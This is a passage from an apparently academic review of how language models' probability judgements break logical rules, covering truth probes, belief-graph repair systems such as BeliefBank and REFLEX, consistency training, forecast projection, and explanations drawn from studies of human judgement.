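A probe could also be accurate because it tracks a property that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list examples such as "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". These properties are hard to tell apart from truth on sentences that researchers can label with confidence.

A property such as "true and commonly believed" doesn't have to follow the rule that a claim can be no more probable than what it implies. If this month has a Friday the 13th, it must have begun on a Sunday, but many people may have noticed the Friday the 13th while few have noticed the Sunday start. A probe for this property might then score the Friday claim above the Sunday claim, even if the model's own credences were coherent.

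Contrast-consistent search is especially prone to picking up features other than truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B, one probe met the method's two conditions almost perfectly but was only 57% accurate. It assigned an average probability of 0.99 to plain sentences and 0.01 to negated ones, so it had mainly learned to detect negation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this can happen with any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe gets a total penalty of zero if it gives "Yes" a 1 and "No" a 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested whether training produces them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many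 of the resulting probes for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, identified the added word perfectly, and their accuracy about the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion.

Adding the ordering rule as a third penalty would help with random words. If the Paris question ended in "Banana" and the France question in "Shed", a probe that gave 1 to "Banana" and 0 to "Shed" would break the rule. But the penalty would not rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinions, which may be coherent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist, because representing what each writer believes helps a model predict text from many writers. So a probe whose scores obeyed the ordering rule would show that the model represents a coherent point of view, but not whose view it is.

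Labels avoid the worst of this, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But researchers can only label what they know. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely held beliefs. Schouten and colleagues left specific people out of their prompts to reduce the risk of picking up a character's beliefs, and they consider their results useful whoever holds the beliefs.

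Even a probe that tracks truth may not track what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them. They therefore argue that a probe's output counts as a model's belief only if the model uses the information.

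Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth direction by changing its activations and seeing what else changes. The results are mixed. Schouten and colleagues' ten-point shift is evidence that the model uses the direction, though they measured the shift with the same direction they had altered, not in the model's answers. Adarsh and colleagues reliably reversed models' outputs by pushing activations along the directions they had found. Ying and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B favour correct answers more strongly by pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth, but its performance got slightly worse when they pushed along the direction that worked for every kind. The model may not use the most general truth direction, even though a probe can read it.

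## How do belief graphs and related methods repair violations?

When a model's answers contradict each other, a separate program can change some of them until they are consistent. Most such programs use a belief graph, a network whose nodes are the model's answers and whose links are the logical relations between them. These programs nearly always make the answers more consistent, because they optimise for consistency. They improve accuracy much less reliably, because a contradiction doesn't by itself show which answer is wrong.

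### Finding the cheapest repair

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is a seal a fish?" with a confidence of 0.6, and "no" to "Does a seal have gills?" with a confidence of 0.8. Fish have gills, so the two answers conflict. To repair this, a researcher records each answer with its confidence as a weight, then adds a link from "a seal is a fish" to "a seal has gills", here with a weight of 1.0. A program then chooses the truth values that minimize the total weight of changed answers and broken links.

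| A seal is a fish | A seal has gills | What breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The link | 1.0 |
| No | No | The first answer | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | The second answer | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | Both answers | 1.4 |

The repair with the lowest total penalty drops the incorrect answer that a seal is a fish. Finding this repair is a weighted maximum satisfiability (weighted MaxSAT) problem. Two statements have only four combinations of true and false, few enough to check by hand, but 350 statements have more than 10^105. A good solver can often find the best combination without trying them all.

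The result depends on the weights. If the model had denied the gills with a confidence of only 0.5, the program would have changed that answer. The model started with one right answer and one wrong one, and this repair would have made them consistent but both wrong. If the link had a weight of only 0.4, the program would have left the contradiction in place.

Many links with small weights can also combine to overturn a correct answer. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that correctly denied that a rat is a cat. The solver changed this answer because many weak links, from facts such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", supported the claim that a rat is a cat. Five links with a weight of 0.2 each total 1.0, enough to outweigh an answer with a weight of 0.9.

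A solver that maximizes total confidence can choose a less probable combination of answers. Suppose two answers with a confidence of 0.6 each conflict with a third that has 0.9. Dropping the third removes 0.9 from the total and dropping the other two removes 1.2, so the solver drops the third, the answer with the highest confidence. But if the answers are independent, the probability that only the third is right is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, while the probability that only the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Weighting answers by the logarithm of their odds avoids this problem. Kassner and colleagues kept the raw confidences but rescaled them, using test questions about seven animals and plants.

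This kind of repair also discards uncertainty. If the answers about seals are independent, ruling out the possibility that a seal is a fish without gills leaves a probability of 0.23 that it is a fish, but the solver outputs only "no".

Repaired answers follow a yes-or-no version of the updating rule as long as the link from the claim to the consequence can't break. If the repair with the lowest penalty accepts the claim, it must accept the consequence too. Learning for certain that the consequence is true then rules out only combinations with higher penalties, so the same repair still has the lowest penalty and the claim stays accepted. If the link can break, the claim is no longer guaranteed to stay accepted. Learning the consequence can also restore a rejected claim. If someone could prove that seals have gills, the solver would restore the answer that a seal is a fish.

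### Where the links come from

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers built four well-known systems around this idea, using models that are now very old. The systems differ mainly in how they find the links.

BeliefBank's rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", come from links that people selected from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, a question-answering model, on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. They measured consistency as the share of rules that held among those whose "if" part the model accepted. Repair raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true facts that get a "yes".

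This gain was large partly because of the kind of mistakes Macaw made. It answered "yes" to about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. A false "yes" tends to clash with several true ones. For example, Macaw answered "yes" to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have caused another clash with "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

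BeliefBank could also add earlier answers to the prompt for a new question. This usually helped, but when the prompt included the false statement "A poodle is not a mammal", Macaw's answer to "Is a poodle a dog?" changed from yes to no. Kassner and colleagues count this as a failure. The new answer is wrong, but it follows from the false statement, because something that isn't a mammal can't be a dog.

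Collecting links by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, a system that uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. This model does natural language inference, so its links may be looser than strict implication. ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score on the BeliefBank facts from 83.1 to 91.4. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated links with the hand-collected ones, consistency rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.4%, but the F1 score fell from 91.4 to 86.2. They suggest that the estimated links may have suited these questions better than the rigid hand-collected ones.

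ConCoRD includes a correction for claims with many consequences. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and the claim implies ten statements, of which the model accepts nine and firmly rejects one. Without the correction, accepting the claim scores 9 multiplied by a penalty of perhaps 0.05 for the violated implication, or 0.45. Rejecting it scores 1, because a false claim violates no implications. ConCoRD would therefore reject the claim over one consequence, and the nine accepted ones would add nothing to its score. With the correction, each accepted consequence gives the claim some support, which in this example is enough for ConCoRD to accept it.

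In strict logic, one false consequence refutes a claim, no matter how many others are true. The correction therefore makes sense only if the denial or the link is probably a mistake, which is often a fair assumption with unreliable models. It also brings the method closer to the updating rule, although the amount of support should depend on how surprising the consequence was, and it doesn't.

The first two systems only compare answers to questions that someone has already asked. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) has GPT-3 write the extra statements. The system asks GPT-3 why a claim might be true and why it might be false, then asks the same two questions about each explanation. For the claim that a war cannot have a tie, one explanation was that a war always has a victor and a loser. The system stops when the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation,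 and it discards branches that never reach such a statement. A natural language inference model supplies the links between statements, and a MaxSAT solver picks the answers.

On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from 60.3% to 85.2%. However, repair doesn't account for the whole gain. Another method, which has the model write down relevant facts but doesn't look for contradictions, reached 75.4%. Writing down facts may therefore explain about 15 of the 25 percentage points.

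*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFLEX, which also gets the links from the language model. For each possible answer to a question, the model writes statements that would together imply it, then statements that would imply those, and so on. It also rates its confidence in each statement and in each rule linking them. The resulting graphs had over 350 statements on average. In one case, the model had answered that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, and it was more confident about spiders. The solver rejected the claim about spiders because it clashed with the model's other answers.

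| System | Where the links come from | What the solver looks for | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, using a database | Least total weight broken | 72.5% → 96.0% | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| Maieutic prompting | An inference model | Greatest total weight kept | – | 60.3% → 85.2% |
| ConCoRD | An inference model | Highest product of odds and link scores | 83.5% → 92.0% | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
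| REFLEX | The language model itself | Least total weight broken | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |

The gains are not directly comparable. BeliefBank and ConCoRD both started from the same size of Macaw and nearly the same facts, but their scores before repair differ by 14 points. The REFLEX figures come from one of three sets of school science questions. Accuracy also barely changed on the other two, rising by 1.0 point on one and falling by 0.2 on the other.

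In 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the most common causes were missing rules and false statements that the model rated with high confidence, at about 30% each. For example, the model correctly rated as false the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water, but it gave high confidence to the claims that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. The solver changed the right answer to fit the two wrong ones. Other errors came from bad rules, such as one that inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery because *some* animals do.

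### Repairs with newer models

More recent methods apply the same idea to much stronger models. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on "case files", each with a list of premises and several questions about whether the premises prove a statement, disprove it or leave it open. After each answer, a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the premises. If they can't, the solver identifies a set of answers that clash, and the model proposes a change.

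This raised the share of case files with no contradictions from 56% to 94%. The accuracy of individual answers changed little and sometimes fell slightly below that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models did not avoid contradictions by giving that answer more often.

Unlike a MaxSAT repair, this method favors earlier answers regardless of the model's confidence in them. If a model answered first that a seal is a fish and then that it has no gills, the method would try to change the second answer, even though the model had higher confidence in it. If the questions were asked in the opposite order, the method would try to change the answer that a seal is a fish. People may find a system easier to work with if it rarely changes its earlier answers, but an early mistake can then make later answers wrong.

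A simpler repair uses only a claim and its negation. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked models whether some premises make a claim true, false or neither ("unknown"), then asked the same about its negation. If a model answers "unknown" for the claim but "false" for its negation, the method asks about the claim again. If the answer is still "unknown", the method changes it to "true". On 204 logic problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 63.7% to 68.1% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 42.2% to 49.0%.

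Claude's scores were low mainly because it answered "unknown" three quarters of the time, under a prompt that did not allow it to reason in writing. The repair corrected many of these answers, but it also led Claude to wrongly give a definite answer to 21 open questions, up from 13. The method used more than four queries per question on average, and Huang and colleagues did not check whether asking the original question that many times would have helped as much.

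Other researchers reuse parts of the older systems. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) has language models build the graph themselves by listing which statements are consistent with one another. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) judges how well supported a model's answer is by checking whether the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. MaxSAT solvers remain in use, though often for a different purpose. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), for example, the solver handles a user's requirements for something like a timetable rather than the model's own answers.

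### Training a model to be consistent

Most of these repairs leave the model itself unchanged, so the same contradiction can return in the next conversation. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead train the model to avoid contradictions. One of their examples is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.3. The training method treats the two answers as independent, so the probability that they break the rule is

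0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63

The rule therefore holds with a probability of 0.37. The loss, which training reduces, is −ln(0.37) ≈ 0.99. Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09, but lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.1 cuts it to 0.07. A model could even reach a loss of zero by denying everything. Calanzone and colleagues therefore also use facts they know to be true. If a daffodil is known to be a flower, both statements must be true, and the loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.31. The model can then reduce the loss only by raising one or both probabilities.

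This loss is stricter than the ordering rule. Anna's brother gave 0.3 to Paris and 0.6 to France, which is coherent. But the loss treats the two answers as independent, which gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 that Anna is in Paris and not in France, so the loss is 0.13. It reaches zero only if he is certain that she isn't in Paris or certain that she is in France. The method therefore pushes a model towards certainty, even when its uncertainty is reasonable. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns.

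They trained Macaw on facts about seven animals and plants and tested it on facts about 85. It reached 99% consistency on implications and an F1 score of 96, compared with 91% and 91 for ConCoRD. They suspect that the training and test facts were very similar, which would make the test easier. The comparison is also uneven because ConCoRD used the training facts only to choose a few settings.

Training a model to follow one logical rule can make it worse at following another. After training on implications alone, Llama 2 7B followed 98% of them. But it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, such as "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird", only 1% of the time, down from 34% before training. When trained on both rules together, it gave opposite answers 82% of the time and followed 79% of the implications.

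Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, combine repair and training. The model starts from a statement, writes others that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program rules out the inconsistent combinations and multiplies the probabilities to find the most probable of the rest. The researchers then train the model on the result. They can also start from a new fact and set it as true, so that the model learns the fact and its consequences together.

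Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can become more accurate by training on its own output, at least in a simplified version of the method that omits the check for contradictions. Suppose the model's starting answers are right at least 80% of the time, and it has a 0.5 probability of answering some related question correctly. Training will help, or at least do no harm, if seeing a correct starting answer raises that probability to 0.625 or more on average. Even if wrong starting answers never lead to a correct one, the overall probability is then at least 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The gain therefore comes from getting the model to use facts it already has but fails to connect.

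On CREAK, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that removes contradictions, accuracy was only 77.5%, which suggests this step matters. But training on the starting statements without any implications or contradictions gave 80.0%. The averages come from three runs each and varied by 3 to 5 points, so it isn't clear how much the implications added.

*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) trains models to unlearn false statements, including any they may have inferred from true ones.

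### Does consistency make answers more accurate?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why consistency may not help much. A model gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote, and 0.50 that the margin will be at least 5%. Winning by 5% implies winning by 1%, so these forecasts break the ordering rule. But the rule doesn't determine whether the first is too low or the second too high. Raising the first to 0.50, lowering the second to 0.40, or setting both to 0.45 would each remove the violation.

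Setting both forecasts to 0.45 repairs the violation with the smallest sum of squared changes. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes that forecast worse. We can't tell from the two original numbers which case we are in.

Even so, this compromise reduces the total error whatever happens in the election. The table shows the sum of squared differences between the forecasts and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

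| Result | Error with 0.40 and 0.50 | Error with 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The same is true of any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, called projection, always reduces their total squared error. This resembles a Dutch book, except that the forecaster loses accuracy instead of money. But the guaranteed gain can be tiny, as it is here, and it applies only to the total. If the candidate loses, for example, the error on the 1% question rises from 0.16 to about 0.20.

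Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which one to change. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or about easier and harder thresholds. GPT-5.1 searches the web, forecasts each event separately and explains its forecasts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the questions, forecasts and explanations together and gives new probabilities. The researchers trained this model to be accurate, stay close to the original forecasts and avoid violations. Their penalty for ordering violations is zero whenever two probabilities are in the right order, so it wouldn't penalise Anna's brother.

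On 1,587 forecasting questions published between May and July 2026, the method reduced the average squared error by 9.3% and the size of ordering violations by 82.5%. The tests also covered several alternatives and versions of the method with one part removed.

| Method | Change in forecast error | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Without the explanations | −2.7% | −79.4% |
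| Without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| With repeated forecasts of one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the explanations | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection removed every violation but reduced the error by only 2.8%. GPT-5.1 also removed every violation when told to, but its forecasts got worse. The error covers only the original questions, not the related ones that Claude wrote, so the guarantee about total error doesn't apply.

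The explanations made the biggest difference to accuracy. Without them, the trained model was nearly as consistent but lost most of its advantage in accuracy. Removing the penalty for violations made the forecasts much less consistent but no less accurate. The model also didn't need to see related questions to be accurate, since it did almost as well with ten forecasts and explanations for a single question. So the method improves both consistency and accuracy, but neither improvement is mostly due to the other.

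Part of the improvement may also come from using more forecasts. Averaging ten ordinary forecasts reduced the error by 6.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the full method's result. The full method was clearly better at avoiding violations, which matters to anyone acting on several related forecasts at once.

The earlier results are consistent with this. Repair helped a lot in BeliefBank because the wrong answers were mostly false "yes" answers that clashed with many true ones, so the contradictions were a good guide to which answer to drop. Repair barely changed accuracy in REFLEX, where some false answers were among those the model was most confident in.

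## Why do models break the rule?

A contradiction is easier to repair if we know what caused it. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "Anna is in Paris" and 0.45 to "Anna is in France". Its answers may vary at random around sensible values. They may reflect how well each statement fits the information it has about Anna, rather than how probable the statement is. They may also reflect how often such sentences appeared in its training data, or the model may not have connected the two statements. Several of these causes can be present in the same model, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart.

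### Random variation

Suppose the model's true credences are 0.50 for Paris and 0.55 for France, which is the right order, but each answer contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so Paris gets the higher number about 36% of the time. Averaging 20 answers to each question reduces this to about 6%.

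Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, use random errors to explain people's mistakes. In their model, a person estimates how often it rains by counting the rainy days they remember, but misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, the average estimate is

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.25, an event with a true probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 30%, and a 90% event gets 70%. Random errors pull estimates towards 50%, but the formula is the same for every statement, so the averages stay in the right order. Single answers can still come out in the wrong order, though never more than half the time.

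To test this, Costello and Watts combined four judgements in a sum that should equal zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The sum adds two terms and subtracts two, so the pull towards 50% should cancel out. Costello and Watts asked 83 people about pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy" and "cold". In 49% of cases, people rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts, yet the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, sums in which one error did not cancel averaged 23 to 27 points, and sums in which two did not cancel averaged 49 and 53, as the model predicts. The fit was not perfect, because two sums that should both have been zero averaged −3.9 and 3.8. Costello and Watts get a mean of −0.01 only by pooling these two sums.

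Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models and found the same pattern. They prefer a different explanation, the Bayesian Sampler. In this model, a reasoner imagines N cases, counts the x cases in which the event happens, and allows for the small sample by adding β imaginary cases to each side:

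estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 4 and β = 2, an event with a 10% probability again gets 30% on average. The two explanations make the same average predictions, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results don't clearly favour either. They choose the Sampler because learning to predict the next word is mathematically similar to Bayesian inference. This reason is weak because the similarity depends on an assumption that they admit may not hold for tokens. The choice hardly matters for the ordering rule, because averaged answers should stay in order under both explanations.

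Both explanations also predict that a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday scenarios. The total differed significantly from 100% for every model, averaging 110% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama interpret totals above 100% as optimism, but their score treats the two answers alike, so a model that overrates whatever outcome the question mentions would also total more than 100%. Either way, a pull towards 50% can't explain these totals.

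Contradictions can also persist through repeated questioning. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that persist across all three from variation between wordings. Direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 0.26 in log-odds (about 6 percentage points near 50%) for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimated persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, which is compatible with zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, which is not. Gemini's estimate can exceed its average difference because it gives more weight to large contradictions. Asking GLM several times and averaging the answers would probably remove much of the problem, but Gemini would keep contradicting itself.

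A defender of the random-error explanation could say that longer statements produce more errors, a possibility Costello and Watts mention. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.10 for "Anna is in Lille" and 0.08 for "Anna is in Lille and it is raining there", with d = 0.10 for the short statement and 0.20 for the long one. The average estimates are then 0.18 and 0.25, so the long statement still gets the higher estimate after averaging. But if the true probabilities were 0.90 and 0.88, the averages would be 0.82 and 0.73, in the right order. This version therefore predicts that reversals will remain after averaging only for improbable statements, which a researcher could check.

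### Judging by plausibility

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), 85% chose the second. This breaks the ordering rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought people had judged how well Linda matched each description, a habit they called representativeness.

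Random errors that affect both statements equally can produce a rate of at most 50%, not 85%. Costello and Watts reply that the experiment exaggerates how often people make the mistake. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, an example of implicature. When experimenters ruled out such readings or had people place bets, the rate fell to between 10% and 50%. People also make the mistake when there is no combined description for Linda to match, for example when the question is whether Bob is a bank teller and Linda a feminist. So the mistake doesn't require representativeness, though representativeness may still play a part in Linda's case.

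Experiments on "unpacking" also suggest that the way an event is described affects how likely people think it is. Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that listing the typical parts of an event raises its judged probability by drawing attention to them. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" may therefore seem more likely than "natural causes", although they mean the same. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing typical parts made no difference, and that listing untypical parts can lower the judged probability. Costello and Watts's model can explain why separate estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, because each part's estimate has its own error. But it doesn't explain why rewording a single statement should change its average estimate.

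If models judge in this way, an odd-sounding consequence could lower their confidence in a claim. "Anna is in Paris" implies "Anna is in a country that borders Brazil", because French Guiana, in South America, is part of France. Learning that Anna is in such a country rules out Germany and Italy, so confidence in Paris should rise. But someone who judges by the picture this brings to mind will think of Peru. A researcher could compare this consequence with "Anna is in a country that borders Spain". If a model's confidence in Paris fell only after the sentence about Brazil, even though the model knew that France borders Brazil, it would probably be judging by plausibility.

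### Linda and newer models

Recent models do well on questions that resemble Linda's. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on ten questions about beliefs, including the conjunction fallacy, which is psychologists' name for the mistake about Linda. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Cho and Koshiyama found that five newer models gave 0% to 10% of conjunctions a higher probability than one of their parts.

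These models may have learned the famous Linda problem rather than the rule. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) raised this possibility after an informal trial that gave ChatGPT the problem with Linda renamed Marta. In *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), Jiang, Xie and colleagues wrote a version about Bob, a keen cyclist who might work for a renewable energy company. They found that changing names and other details that don't affect the logic can change models' answers.

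In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. OpenAI's o1 solved 87% of the originals but only 60% of the easy versions, and o3's score fell from 88% to 74%. On 22 of the easy versions, o1 wrongly repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. On a subset of the easy puzzles, every model did better when a new story replaced the familiar one but the logic stayed the same, so memory of the originals was at least part of the problem.

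The implication is also easy to see in a conjunction, because "A and B" contains A. Implications about the share of a region that an army controls don't look like the Linda problem, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 got them wrong. Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether a model's probability moves steadily in one direction as evidence for or against a statement builds up. The same five models got this wrong in 27% to 47% of cases. That test concerns support rather than strict implication, but it suggests the models' good results on conjunctions don't carry over to probability judgements in general.

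One way to test whether plausibility causes the error is to replace the misleading words with meaningless labels. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models reason better after this replacement. If a model ranks "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" too high but ranks "Linda is a K7 and an R2" correctly, the error probably comes from its idea of feminists and bank tellers.

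Even so, not all current models overrate detailed claims. When Potash asked about claims made up of several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give them a higher probability than their other answers implied, as someone misled by a good story would. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them a lower one.

### Does listing the steps help?

If a detailed story seems more probable than it is, listing everything that has to happen might correct the mistake. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that such lists can push confidence too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In the best-known example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won, and although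 a single result can't show that 2% was wrong, there are two reasons to be suspicious of such calculations.

The chance of each step should take into account that the earlier steps succeeded, and people find this hard. Suppose Anna plans to move to Paris, which requires five steps, such as finding a job and a flat. Half of the people with such plans are well organised and complete each step 95% of the time, and the other half do so 45% of the time. Someone who considers each step separately will estimate 70% for each, and 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17 for the move. The correct figure is

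0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.45^5 ≈ 0.40

Anyone who has completed four steps is almost certainly well organised, so the fifth is much more likely than 70%.

People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. In Costello and Watts's model, an error rate of 10% turns a true probability of 95% into an average estimate of 86%. If a claim depends on five independent steps, each with a true probability of 95%, multiplying these average estimates gives 47% instead of 77%.

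Listing the steps is still sound if they are all necessary and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. It can also expose a mistake. If Anna's friend gives the move a probability of 0.60 but finding a flat only 0.40, those credences break the ordering rule, and lowering the 0.60 may be the right correction. Calling the argument a fallacy does not show that any of its numbers are wrong.

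This matters for the updating rule because every necessary step is a consequence of the claim. If the friend hears that Anna has found a flat, the friend should become more confident in the move. But the news may also remind the friend of four other steps and make the friend less confident. The drop then comes from thinking about the remaining steps, not from learning about the flat. A researcher could check this by listing all five steps before the first measurement.

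Potash's results suggest that breaking a question down doesn't reliably help models. Answers calculated from a model's own estimates were closer to the truth than its direct answers in only 39% to 49% of cases. When the two answers were far apart, the calculated one was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. These calculations averaged over possible explanations instead of multiplying steps, so they don't settle the dispute, but they suggest that the better method depends on the model.

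### Shortcuts from training text

A model may also judge an inference by how familiar its conclusion is. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. They then replaced the verb in the first sentence at random, so that the second almost never followed. One such pair was "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Models were about twice as likely to answer wrongly that the second sentence followed when they already considered it true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B).

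Names seem to trigger these memories. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the valid inferences in their original form, such as the step from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice". Replacing the names left the logic unchanged, but the share fell to 76% with labels such as "location X" and to 55% with other well-known names.

The second shortcut uses word frequency. "Anna whispered to Ben" implies "Anna talked to Ben", and the more general word, "talk", is also more common. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that general verbs are on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs that imply them. A model that accepts any inference from a rarer word to a more common one will therefore often be right. But when McKenna and colleagues masked the names in their random pairs, models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as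 likely to accept a false inference if it went in this direction.

Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in later open models. Llama 3 70B scored 84 on inferences where the shortcut gives the right answer and 71 where it gives the wrong one. Training Llama 3 8B on more examples of inference raised its score by 11 points where the shortcut works and hardly changed it where the shortcut fails. The gap between the two scores grew from 12 points to 23, so the model may have learned the shortcut better than the logic.

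Both studies tested judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, not of how probable each sentence is. If the same shortcuts affect credences, a model might be more confident in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" than in "The Eiffel Tower is in a country that borders Brazil", because the first appears far more often in its training data. Word frequency should usually help a model follow the ordering rule, since general words tend to be common. But it would hurt in cases such as "Anna has a dog", which implies "Anna has a canid", because "canid" is more general than "dog" but rarer. To test for these shortcuts, a researcher could replace familiar names with invented ones, or "canid" with "animal of the dog family", and see whether the order of the two credences changes.

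### Separate answers and missed implications

Models contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers, so the lack of a shared record between conversations must be part of the explanation. But something else must produce the contradictions that a record lets a model correct. Anna's brother could answer questions about Paris and France on different days, without notes, and still be coherent if both answers came from the same stable credences.

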